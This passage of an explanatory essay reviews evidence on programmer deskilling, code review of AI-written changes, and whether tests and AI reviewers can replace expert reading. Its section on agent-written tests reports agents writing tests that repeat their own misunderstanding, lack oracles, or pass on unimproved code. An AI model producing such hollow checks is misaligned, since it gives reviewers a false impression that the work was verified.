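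In another answer, 48% said they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, by far the most common response (Stack Overflow, 2026). This is a sensible policy for anyone who can tell which outputs are easy to verify. The statistician thought her routine was easy to check, and it passed her check.

The results of two other surveys seem to conflict. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers, and 59% of those who regularly use AI said it helps them learn new technologies faster, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. In a survey of 1,000 developers by the software company Adaptavist, 63% said AI had reduced how much they learn from hands-on coding, according to ITPro's *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology*. Both could be true of the same programmer. With AI, she might start using a new library in an afternoon instead of a week, but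 know less about it than if she had struggled for the week.

Our World in Data warns that Stack Overflow's respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. A bigger problem is that people may not know how much skill they have lost. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who worked without AI said they had learned more, and on average they were right. But in a study by the research organisation METR, which Anthropic mentions in its report, experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped up their work. So people's impressions are somewhat informative, but they can be systematically biased.

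Programmers' impressions of their own skill are probably better evidence of how well they write code than of how well they judge it. A programmer who forgets how to write a loop finds out as soon as she tries, but if she stops noticing a certain kind of fault, she approves the code and feels no different. A developer who feels sharp might therefore have lost more skill than one who reports a decline. The developer who told 404 Media that AI is "making me dumber for sure" may be describing slower recall, fatigue or dislike of the new work, as well as a real loss of skill.

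Records of what people study have a similar weakness, because they don't show what anyone can do. Use of the training company O'Reilly's programming-fundamentals material in the UK fell by 74% in a year, while use of its generative AI material rose by 89%. According to ITPro's *The challenge now is making sure the next generation develops those same*, the company thinks developers are learning on the job and spending their formal training time on AI, rather than losing skills. This could be true of people who already know the fundamentals, but newcomers who skip the same courses may have no earlier experience to rely on.

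### Doctors and pilots

A 2025 study in medicine measured experts' performance without AI before and after they started using it. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system for colonoscopies that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors then used it in some examinations and not in others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

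People who fear deskilling would expect a result like this, and it comes from experts doing their real jobs. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so other changes could have caused the drop. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even with AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Since such systems usually raise detection rates, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

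Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors might instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less carefully when there wasn't one. Patients would be just as badly off at first, but doctors could correct a lapse of attention much sooner than a loss of skill. A hospital could remind them to search every part of the image, while doctors who had forgotten what a flat growth looks like would need retraining.

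Evidence from aviation suggests some skills last much better than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the flying was automatic. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their minds wander more often during automated flight tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

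The study tested each pilot only in one period, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost since training. But it complicates Bainbridge's account, whose first example of a fading skill was manual control. Judging code is almost entirely mental work, so it is closer to noticing a failed instrument than to holding a steady course. The finding about wandering minds also fits Shen and Tamkin's results, where people who thought about the code while AI helped them tended to learn more. Both findings are correlations, though, and some people may be better at concentrating.

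The comparisons with doctors and pilots also have limits. Doctors and pilots look for a fairly stable set of dangers, while programmers face new libraries and languages every few years. Some of a programmer's knowledge would therefore become useless even if she wrote all her code by hand. She can forget how to arrange memory on a processor that nobody uses any more, for example, without losing a skill she needs.

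### How fast lost skill returns

Psychology offers some support for the engineer who thought his skills could come back. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, then timed how long he needed to relearn them. He needed less time than at first, even for lists he could no longer recite. Psychologists call this difference "savings". A programmer who wrote low-level code for ten years should therefore relearn it faster, and probably much faster, than a newcomer could learn it.

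It is harder to say how long this would take. Memorising syllables is very different from judging a memory-handling routine, and Ebbinghaus tested only himself. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and that they lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Most of those experiments taught people a new task and tested them after a break. A programmer with ten years of practice might forget more slowly, and she still uses some of her skill when she works with agents, because she reads code, sets tasks and discusses designs.

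Some parts of the skill may also last longer than others. The lapsed low-level programmer could look up any number format he had forgotten, but he might be slower to ask how large a running total could get, because he used to ask that out of habit. If so, he would need practice more than a reference book, and he would have to realise this before he approved the routine. A team that expects its experts to relearn when necessary needs a way to tell when they should.

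### Keeping a skill in use

The mathematics trial offers the best evidence that a tool's design can protect learning. In it, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues also gave some students a version of the chatbot that offered hints prepared by teachers instead of simply giving answers. Those students avoided most of the harm seen with the ordinary chatbot. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is stronger evidence than Shen and Tamkin's six patterns, though it concerns schoolwork rather than programming.

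AI can also coach people while they do the practice themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews another trial, in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. Most measures of their skill improved substantially. A programmer could similarly find a fault herself and then ask the model to criticise her diagnosis. Several AI products, including Claude Code and ChatGPT, have learning modes meant to encourage this kind of use. The trials didn't test those modes on programmers, so we don't yet know how well they work, especially for people who can turn them off when a deadline is near.

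For someone learning a new library, Shen and Tamkin's results suggest asking AI about concepts, or asking for an explanation along with the code. People in their study who asked only conceptual questions finished in 22 minutes on average, and those who asked for explanations in 24, compared with 19.5 for people who had AI write everything. The extra two to five minutes are worth spending on a library one will use for years, but could be wasted on a library one will never use again. They are also harder to justify in a company that asks for 20 pull requests a day.

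Experts need to keep using a skill to retain it. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if managers rejected that idea. Some of Anthropic's engineers choose to solve a problem by hand occasionally, even when they know Claude could do it. Cassidy Williams of GitHub similarly told IT Brew that programmers should open an editor and write code. None of them has measured how much practice is enough, and an hour a week on easy problems may do little for someone who has to judge difficult ones.

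Ed Frederici, the technology chief of the software company Appfire, suggests having developers explain aloud why they accepted AI-written code. This could expose a misunderstanding, provided the listener knows enough to challenge a weak answer. He also suggests watching for a rise in defects or security incidents as a sign that a developer is losing skill. That measure is less reliable, because someone who ships eight times as much code may have more defects without being less skilled. A developer who no longer notices faults could also have an excellent record until someone else finds them.

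Practice in judging code also needs feedback. Bainbridge argued that operators learn only if they find out how well their actions worked, and a reviewer who misses a fault may not hear about it for months, if ever. To make up for this, a team could collect its past faulty changes and ask reviewers to find the faults before showing them the answers. It could model these exercises on Oertel and colleagues' planted faults. Like any simulator, the collection could contain only known faults. For unknown faults, Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

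## How well do experts review AI-written code at work?

Before AI, finding defects was only a small part of what code review did. In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird classified 570 comments from code reviews at Microsoft and found that only 14% concerned defects. Many others suggested ways to make working code clearer, or asked or explained what a change was for. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists further purposes that earlier research had identified: spreading knowledge of the code around a team, training newcomers, keeping people aware of each other's work and controlling what gets added to a project.

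The 14% shows how much of review depended on two people talking, but not how many faults reviewers missed, because a sound change gives them no defect to comment on. A reviewer could ask why a payment program retried three times instead of five, and the author would know. A coding agent can also give a reason, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's account of its own reasoning may be invented.

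### Why a generated change is harder to judge

Suppose a shop's payment program sometimes charges a customer twice when the connection to the bank fails. A programmer who fixes this by hand has to find the code that retries payments and learn how the program records which payments went through. Spinellis describes this need to understand code before changing it as a control gate. A colleague reviewing her fix could therefore assume that at least one person had understood it.

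An AI agent can write a fix and open a pull request before anyone understands the problem or the code, and even the developer who asked for the fix may not have read it. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, studied 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News. In one, a reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another reviewer asked colleagues whether they knew what their code did, learned that they didn't, and refused to approve it. The researchers found these posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", which favors complaints, so the posts can't show how common the problem is. People could also submit code they didn't understand long before they had agents, by copying it from websites and adjusting it until it worked.

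Faults in generated code may also be harder to see. A programmer might leave an unfinished comment or a badly named variable near the part she was unsure of, and a reviewer would look there first. Generated code is often as tidy where it is wrong as where it is right. Spinellis thinks this is because models produce the most probable next piece of text, so even their faulty code looks plausible. In the Sonar survey, 61% of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits from this worry, but the result fits what Spinellis describes.

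Automation bias, or checking a machine's work too little, could add to the problem. It leads people to accept something wrong that the system offered, such as a function that duplicates an existing one (an error of commission), or to miss something the system left out (an error of omission). For example, an agent might write code that prevents a double charge when the connection fails, but not when a customer presses the button twice. This omission is particularly hard to spot because every line in the change is correct.

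AI reviewers may encourage the same habit. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, relays accounts of developers who approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention, and they found more minor faults, but the number of serious faults they found did not increase.

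### Where reviewers look

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people look less carefully at code they believe a machine wrote, as they would under the simplest form of automation bias. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. The same passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

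Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. They spent about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that usually took 15, and about 15 extra seconds on a more complex one that usually took 25. But their eyes still moved across the code in jumps of the same length. The researchers took this to mean that participants weren't reading more thoroughly, though many of them thought they were.

So the label didn't make people relax, at least not in a laboratory where they had up to ten minutes to review about 77 lines of code. The study can't show whether looking longer helped, because the researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but didn't score who found them.

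What participants looked for depended partly on how much they trusted AI. Twelve of the 32 changed their criteria when code was labelled as AI-written. Those with more trust in AI tended to check style and consistency, while those with less checked logic. One test manager, who expected more logical errors from people than from AI, paid little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare. A reviewer with these priorities could easily approve the incomplete payment fix.

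Fourteen participants also used the prompt, which the researchers had printed above each labelled passage. Some compared the code with the prompt to see whether the tool had done what it was asked. This would catch a program that departs from the request, but it wouldn't help if the request mentioned only failed connections.

### How much time does each change get?

Even an unbiased reviewer has limited time. If she reviews code for ten hours a week and receives 20 changes, she can spend half an hour on each. If she received eight times as many, she would need 80 hours a week to spend the same time on each.

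Anthropic reports eightfold growth in its engineers' merged code, but figures from elsewhere are lower. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% over a year and the number of significant lines per change by 106%, according to Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*. Each developer therefore produced about three times as much code. The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found much smaller increases across many firms. Code rose by 30%, pull requests by 23%, and the share of employees who review code by 14%, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. Those figures predate the study's updated version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

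These increases would affect the reviewer as follows:

| | Changes a week | Time for each change | Time for as much code as one change used to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Chen and Stratton's firms | 22 | 28 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Meta | 30 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Eight times as many changes | 160 | 3¾ minutes | 3¾ minutes |

The calculation divides the work equally among reviewers and keeps her hours fixed, which may be too pessimistic. In a survey of 705 developers by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, 67% said they spent more time reviewing AI-written code than a year earlier. But the share who used AI to write at least half their code rose from 12% to 42% in the same year, as Inc. Russia reports, so some of the extra time may have come from reviewing less human-written code.

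Chen and Stratton found that reviews had become slower but not obviously more careless. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and the number of comments on each rose by 35%. Most of those days were presumably spent waiting. A long queue is frustrating for the company, which in this study didn't finish significantly more software, but it's also a sign that reviewers aren't simply approving everything. So are the extra comments, unless many came from automated tools.

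Other records suggest that some teams no longer review every change. *Agentic Code Review*, by the engineer Addy Osmani, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work. In that data, the number of changes merged with no review rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI. It's hard to know how serious this is without the starting figure. If unreviewed changes went from 10 in every 100 to 13, for example, most changes would still get a review.

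In open-source projects, by contrast, people seem to have become more careful with agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that more than half of merged pull requests by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share was close to 14%, about the same as for pull requests by people. However, in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Review counts also don't measure how carefully anyone read the code, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time.

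### What reviewers say they understand

LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, asked more directly how well developers understand AI-generated code. It surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

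The 58% would be more alarming if the survey had found a lower figure for code written by colleagues, which reviewers probably didn't understand in every detail either. The closest comparison is that only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and "very confident" is a demanding standard. Still, understanding the intent of code isn't enough to catch some serious faults. The statistician knew exactly what her averaging routine was for, but that didn't reveal its fault, which was in the word `float`.

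In a separate survey by LeadDev, 57% of organisations required people to review all AI-generated code manually. Such rules don't solve this problem, because a company can check that someone opened and approved a change more easily than it can check that they understood it.

Differences in wording explain some of the apparent conflict between surveys. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026, and 89.8% said they regularly verify AI-generated code. In the Sonar survey, 48% of developers said they *always* verify it before adding it to a project, according to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026). ITPro's headline turned this into nearly half of developers not checking the code at all, but some of the 52% who don't always verify it may check it nearly every time.

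In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 78.1% of respondents used manual review, more than used automated tests. But survey answers like these don't show how good the checks are. Someone who glances through the code once could truthfully say that they always verify it. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited largely through social media, and about two-thirds had five years' experience or less.

Surveys by companies that sell a remedy for the problem they report need extra caution. TestMu AI, which sells software-testing tools, reported that 81% of teams had merged AI-generated code they didn't fully understand. A team presumably counts towards this figure even if it did so only once. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* also gives rates of 29% for teams that use AI to judge generated code and 15% for teams that don't. Combining these groups can't give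 a rate above 29%, so the two lower figures must measure something narrower, perhaps teams that merge such code often.

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs as they run, found that technology leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's when they reviewed it. Once in use, the AI-generated code caused nearly twice as many critical problems as human-written code that colleagues had reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. Most teams in the study also said they often released AI-generated code without checking it line by line, so the comparison may be between code that people had read closely and code that they hadn't. The result therefore doesn't prove that reviewers can't see the faults, since closer reading might have removed much of the difference.

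Some responses to developer surveys may be written by AI. When Gullstrand Heander and colleagues asked developers about a new review tool, they received 97 responses and threw out 54 that appeared to be AI-generated.

### How professionals describe the work

Before that survey, the same researchers held a workshop with 17 practitioners, in collaboration with JetBrains. The participants wrote down 64 difficulties with reviewing AI-generated changes to several files at once, then voted on which groups of difficulties were dangerous, annoying or easy. Broken code came up most often, in 13 notes, but 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous" went to the group about trust and the other 5 to lack of control. Participants complained that they couldn't tell which parts of a change the model had low confidence in, or what assumptions the change relied on, so they seem to have worried more about not knowing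 where to look for faults than about faults in general.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a related change in security work. Its researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them complete tasks with AI. The engineers used to think about security while they wrote code, but now seemed to leave much of it until they reviewed the result. For example, a programmer who writes a login page by hand has to decide what happens after ten wrong passwords when she reaches the code that would count them, while a reviewer has to remember to check for this.

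Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to conduct 20 to 50 interviews about how professionals evaluate AI-generated code, repeatedly asking people why they prefer one kind of check to another. They have already collected 163 survey responses from Finland, but their published plan, *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, contains no findings on the question yet.

### Working code that isn't secure

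Early experiments on whether AI makes code less secure had conflicting results. Neil Perry and colleagues gave programming tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those who used Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a linked list (a chain of records that each hold the memory address of the next) in C. One wrong address in such code can corrupt data or let an attacker in. Codex helped the students write working code, and any increase in critical security bugs was at most about 10%.

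In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 44 professional developers hired through a freelancing website. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot (running GPT-4o) and another without AI. The developers could search the web during both tasks and knew that the researchers would judge the security of their code.

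One task was to open a secure connection to a server. A server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed document that includes its name. The program has to check that the certificate is genuine and that the name on it matches the intended server. If it skips the second check, an attacker with a genuine certificate for his own website can impersonate that server. All 44 programs connected successfully, but none checked the name.

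The developers didn't know that the check was missing. When the researchers asked whether they had solved the task securely, only one of the 22 who used Copilot and three of the 22 who didn't said no. Nearly everyone was overconfident even without Copilot, so the difference between the groups was too small to confirm Perry and colleagues' finding that AI makes people overconfident. Lack of time is a poor explanation for the missing check, because the developers had two hours for both tasks and on average spent 14 minutes on this one with Copilot and 26 minutes without it.

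The other, harder task was to write a program that gets a user's permission to count the unread messages in a Gmail account. Only 10 of 22 developers got this working by themselves, compared with 20 of 22 with Copilot, and every version had security flaws. This is an example of Spinellis's control gate, because the 12 developers who failed without AI had no working program to release. The gate didn't stop the other 10, though, because a program can work without being secure.

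Copilot could easily fix some of the flaws when asked. The researchers later took the developers' saved conversations with Copilot and added a request to improve the code according to good security practice. Copilot corrected an outdated or unspecified security protocol in 13 of 14 programs, and added the missing name check in 42% of the programs that needed it. Only two of the 44 developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot themselves. But for the Gmail task, Copilot failed to mention several missing protections even when asked. Models newer than GPT-4o may add more of these checks without being told.

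### Too little time or too little skill?

The developers in this experiment had time and a warning but lacked competence in security. AI didn't cause that lack, since they did just as badly without AI. The reviewers in the LeadDev survey described different problems. When asked for the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 45% named the capacity to review code. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system and how much it could break. That context is a form of familiarity, which a competent programmer can gain by reading if she has enough time.

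How much each shortage matters depends on how much code a reviewer has to read. Suppose that a fully competent reviewer finds 80% of the faults in an ordinary change in half an hour, and that each minute gives her the same chance of finding a fault that remains. A second reviewer works just as quickly, but half of the faults are of kinds he would never recognise. With the reading times from the earlier table, they would find these shares:

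| | Time for the same amount of code | Recognises every kind of fault | Recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 minutes | 80% | 40% |
| Chen and Stratton's firms | 26 minutes | 76% | 38% |
| Meta | 10 minutes | 40% | 20% |
| Eight times as many changes | 3¾ minutes | 18% | 9% |

The 80% and the half are invented, but they illustrate how shortages of time and knowledge combine. In Chen and Stratton's firms, the increase in volume lowers the competent reviewer's share by only 4 percentage points, while gaps in knowledge lower the other reviewer's share by 38. With eight times as many changes, lack of time matters more. Restoring the second reviewer's half hour would raise his share from 9% to 40%, while teaching him everything he doesn't know would raise it only to 18%. But no amount of extra time would raise his share above 50%.

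Lack of time and context probably explains most of the trouble that reviewers have with changes in their own field at companies where AI has multiplied the amount of code. Lack of competence matters more for security and low-level code, as it did before AI. There is much less evidence that experienced reviewers have become worse at recognising faults. Most companies couldn't check this from their own records, because only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations count the defects that get past review. An experiment could give reviewers the same faulty changes with five minutes, half an hour or a whole day to read them. Reviewers who found a fault only in the longer sessions would have lacked time, while those who still missed it after a day would probably have lacked competence.

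A team that can't read everything closely has to choose what to read. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions, databases and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Under this rule, the double-charge fix would go to someone who knows how customers press buttons. But 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look, and some dangerous changes fit none of Gill's categories. For example, the statistician's routine only averages a column of ones and zeros, so most people sorting changes by risk would put it near the bottom.

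## Can tests, AI reviewers or proofs replace the expert's own reading?

A team that sorts changes by risk probably wouldn't read the statistician's averaging routine. The routine's running total stops at 16,777,216, so it reports that 84% of 20 million parcels arrived on time when the true share is 90%. Nobody would need to read the routine if another check caught the fault, but the fifth premise of the worry is that no other check makes up for the lack of a competent reader. The main other checks are tests, AI reviewers and mathematical proofs.

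### Tests that need no knowledge of C

The statistician's trial on a million records was an example test, which checks a chosen input against a known answer, but the file was too small to reveal the error. A test with 20 million ones would have given an average of 0.839 instead of 1. She could have set it up in a minute, but she had no reason to think the number of records mattered.

She wouldn't have to think of each example if a testing tool generated the inputs at random. The programmer writes down a property that every correct answer must have, and the tool tries thousands of inputs, looking for one where the code's answer lacks that property. A weak property catches few faults. For example, the faulty routine's average lies between 0 and 1 however long the file is, so checking only for that would miss the fault. These tools also tend to generate mostly short inputs, which run quickly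 and are easy to examine, and the faulty routine would pass on a million random lists of a few hundred zeros and ones.

If the routine accepts any 32-bit numbers, though, a list of only three can expose the fault, such as 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, in that order. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, and the routine reports an average of 0 instead of one third. A generator that could choose large numbers of both signs might produce a list like this. But the statistician would restrict it to zeros and ones, because a parcel is either late or on time, and no short list of zeros and ones reveals the fault.

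She could do better by testing a property from her own field, that duplicating every record in a file leaves the average unchanged. If she kept doubling her file of a million old records, the routine would return 0.900 for 2, 4, 8 and 16 million records, then 0.524 for 32 million. She could see that something was wrong without knowing the true average or anything about number formats.

The third method is to compare the routine's output with that of a slow version she trusts, as the Utah researchers compared compilers with each other. Her usual tools are slow, but she can use them to average the full file once. They would give 0.900 where the new routine gives 0.839. The comparison can't reveal an error that both versions share. If the slow one also kept a 32-bit total, both would give 0.839.

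| Check | A million records | The full 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| The result matches a known answer | Passes | Fails, if she knows the answer |
| The average lies between 0 and 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Copying every record changes nothing | Passes | Fails (0.839, then 0.419) |
| The slow version agrees | Passes | Fails (0.900 against 0.839) |

Three of the four checks catch the fault, but only when they run on full-size data. She could follow the rule "Test with more data than you ever expect to have" for any routine in any language, but it wouldn't protect her from a fault that depends on something other than size.

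### When the same model writes the tests

A coding agent often writes the tests along with the code, and the tests can repeat its misunderstanding. Suppose the analyst asks in May for last year's sales, and the agent uses the calendar year instead of her company's April-to-March year. The report will leave out this February's sales, which belong in it. The agent might also write a test to confirm that those sales don't appear, and the incorrect code would pass it.

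A fault in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption, shows how a check can miss an error by repeating it. One of OpenSSL's commands signs files so that other people can tell whether anyone has altered them. According to OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the command ignored everything after the first 16 megabytes when it used certain signing methods, and still reported success. If someone had used it to both sign and verify a 20-megabyte file, the signature would have appeared valid even if an attacker had changed the last 4 megabytes. A program that verified the whole file through OpenSSL's library functions would have rejected the signature.

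Some evidence suggests that AI-written tests share the weaknesses of AI-written code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the errors of AI-written checks clustered tightly, while people's errors varied widely. The tests tended to check for the kinds of mistake that models make and leave out the kinds that people make.

Many agent-written tests check very little. A test needs some way to decide whether an output is right, which testers call an oracle. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files from pull requests by five coding agents, and 80.2% contained weak oracles or no explicit ones. A test without an oracle can still reveal a crash, but the statistician's routine never crashes. The figure may somewhat overstate the problem, because Banik classified the changes by syntax, and some may rely on checks elsewhere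 in the project.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to speed up slow code. Of 30 fixes that maintainers had accepted, 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower in the main measurement. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can help check that the program still gives the same answers, but they can't show that it is faster. Only about one fix in nine included a test of speed.

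When a change is meant to fix a wrong answer, a reviewer can easily check whether the new test has any value by running it on the old code, where it should fail. FrontierCode, a benchmark described in a company blog post by Hyrax (2026), applies this check to agents' tests automatically. The check would not help the analyst, though, because a test written for the wrong twelve months could fail on the old code and pass on the new.

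### Would a maintainer accept code that passes?

Even good tests don't check everything an expert looks for. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much they miss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI systems real problems from open-source projects and scores their patches with tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and decide whether they would accept them. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

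The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the models against 68% instead of 100%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught those failures. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of the program's output can't detect. The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

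The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Hyrax reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached 51.8% on the easier part of FrontierCode, which tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch. The two results don't show how fast models are improving, because FrontierCode's tasks and scoring differ from METR's. Opus 4.8 is also no longer the latest model.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that programmers write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in only one of 27 problems. Tests that let bad patches through seem to be the larger problem, at least in that benchmark.

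### What Anthropic's AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer reads the code itself, so it can comment on things that don't show up in the output. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system the company uses on nearly all its own pull requests. Several agents look for faults in parallel, try to confirm what they find, and rank the results by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the system. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

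That is a very low rate of false alarms, even if some engineers ignored bad findings without marking them. An engineer who didn't understand a warning about memory might also have accepted it to be safe. But the figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed. A system that reported one obvious fault a year and missed all the others could have no false alarms.

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* comes closer to measuring what automated checks miss. In it, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, estimates that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the checks of the time, so they were probably harder to find than most. Catching a third of them is a good result for an additional check but would be a poor one for the only check. The estimate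 may also be too high, because the review agents can consult records of past incidents. If those records covered these bugs, the agents had help that they wouldn't have with a new one.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a faulty change to Claude Code released in March 2026 had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later step, so the model kept forgetting why it had made its earlier changes. The fault affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

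The company later reran its AI reviewer on the same change, with access to the related code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test was easier to set up than a real review because engineers already knew the change contained a fault, but this was true for both models. AI reviewers may therefore catch faults next year that they miss this year, so their past failures are weak evidence of how good they will become.

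Anthropic already lets AI review replace human reading for some code. Clinton says the company sorts its code by risk and keeps human review for regulated or truly critical parts. Claude can review and merge other changes, and people then check a sample of them, with riskier changes sampled more often.

### Flaws that experts had missed for years

AI has already outdone experts at finding some kinds of fault in code they had read. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published 12 security flaws, including the one that ignored part of a file. It credited researchers at the security company AISLE with finding all 12, one of them jointly with someone else. AISLE used an AI system to find them, and some dated back as far as 1998. OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed the flaws and released repairs, some of which AISLE had written, so the evidence that the flaws were real doesn't depend on AISLE's own scoring.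 In April the project patched seven more flaws, five of which AISLE had found, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*.

Other projects have had similar results. OpenAI says its model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, although people were already discussing a third of them publicly (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla, the browser's maker, said elite human researchers could have found every one (Security Affairs, *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*).

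Mozilla's point fairly corrects any claim that AI can find flaws that people can't. But it matters less to someone deciding which check to rely on, because experts went years without finding the flaws in OpenSSL that they presumably could have found.

However, code can still have faults after an AI system reports none. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reports that a scan by the AI system Mythos found one vulnerability and about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Earlier AI tools had led to more repairs, which Stenberg considers natural because they had easier bugs to find. In September, AISLE announced six more vulnerabilities in curl after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none.

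Somebody also has to judge the findings. OpenSSL received just over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, and only 43 led to a published vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Engineers still had to investigate the rest, and showing that attackers can't exploit something can take longer than confirming that they can. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days of work. He considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at determining whether they matter for security.

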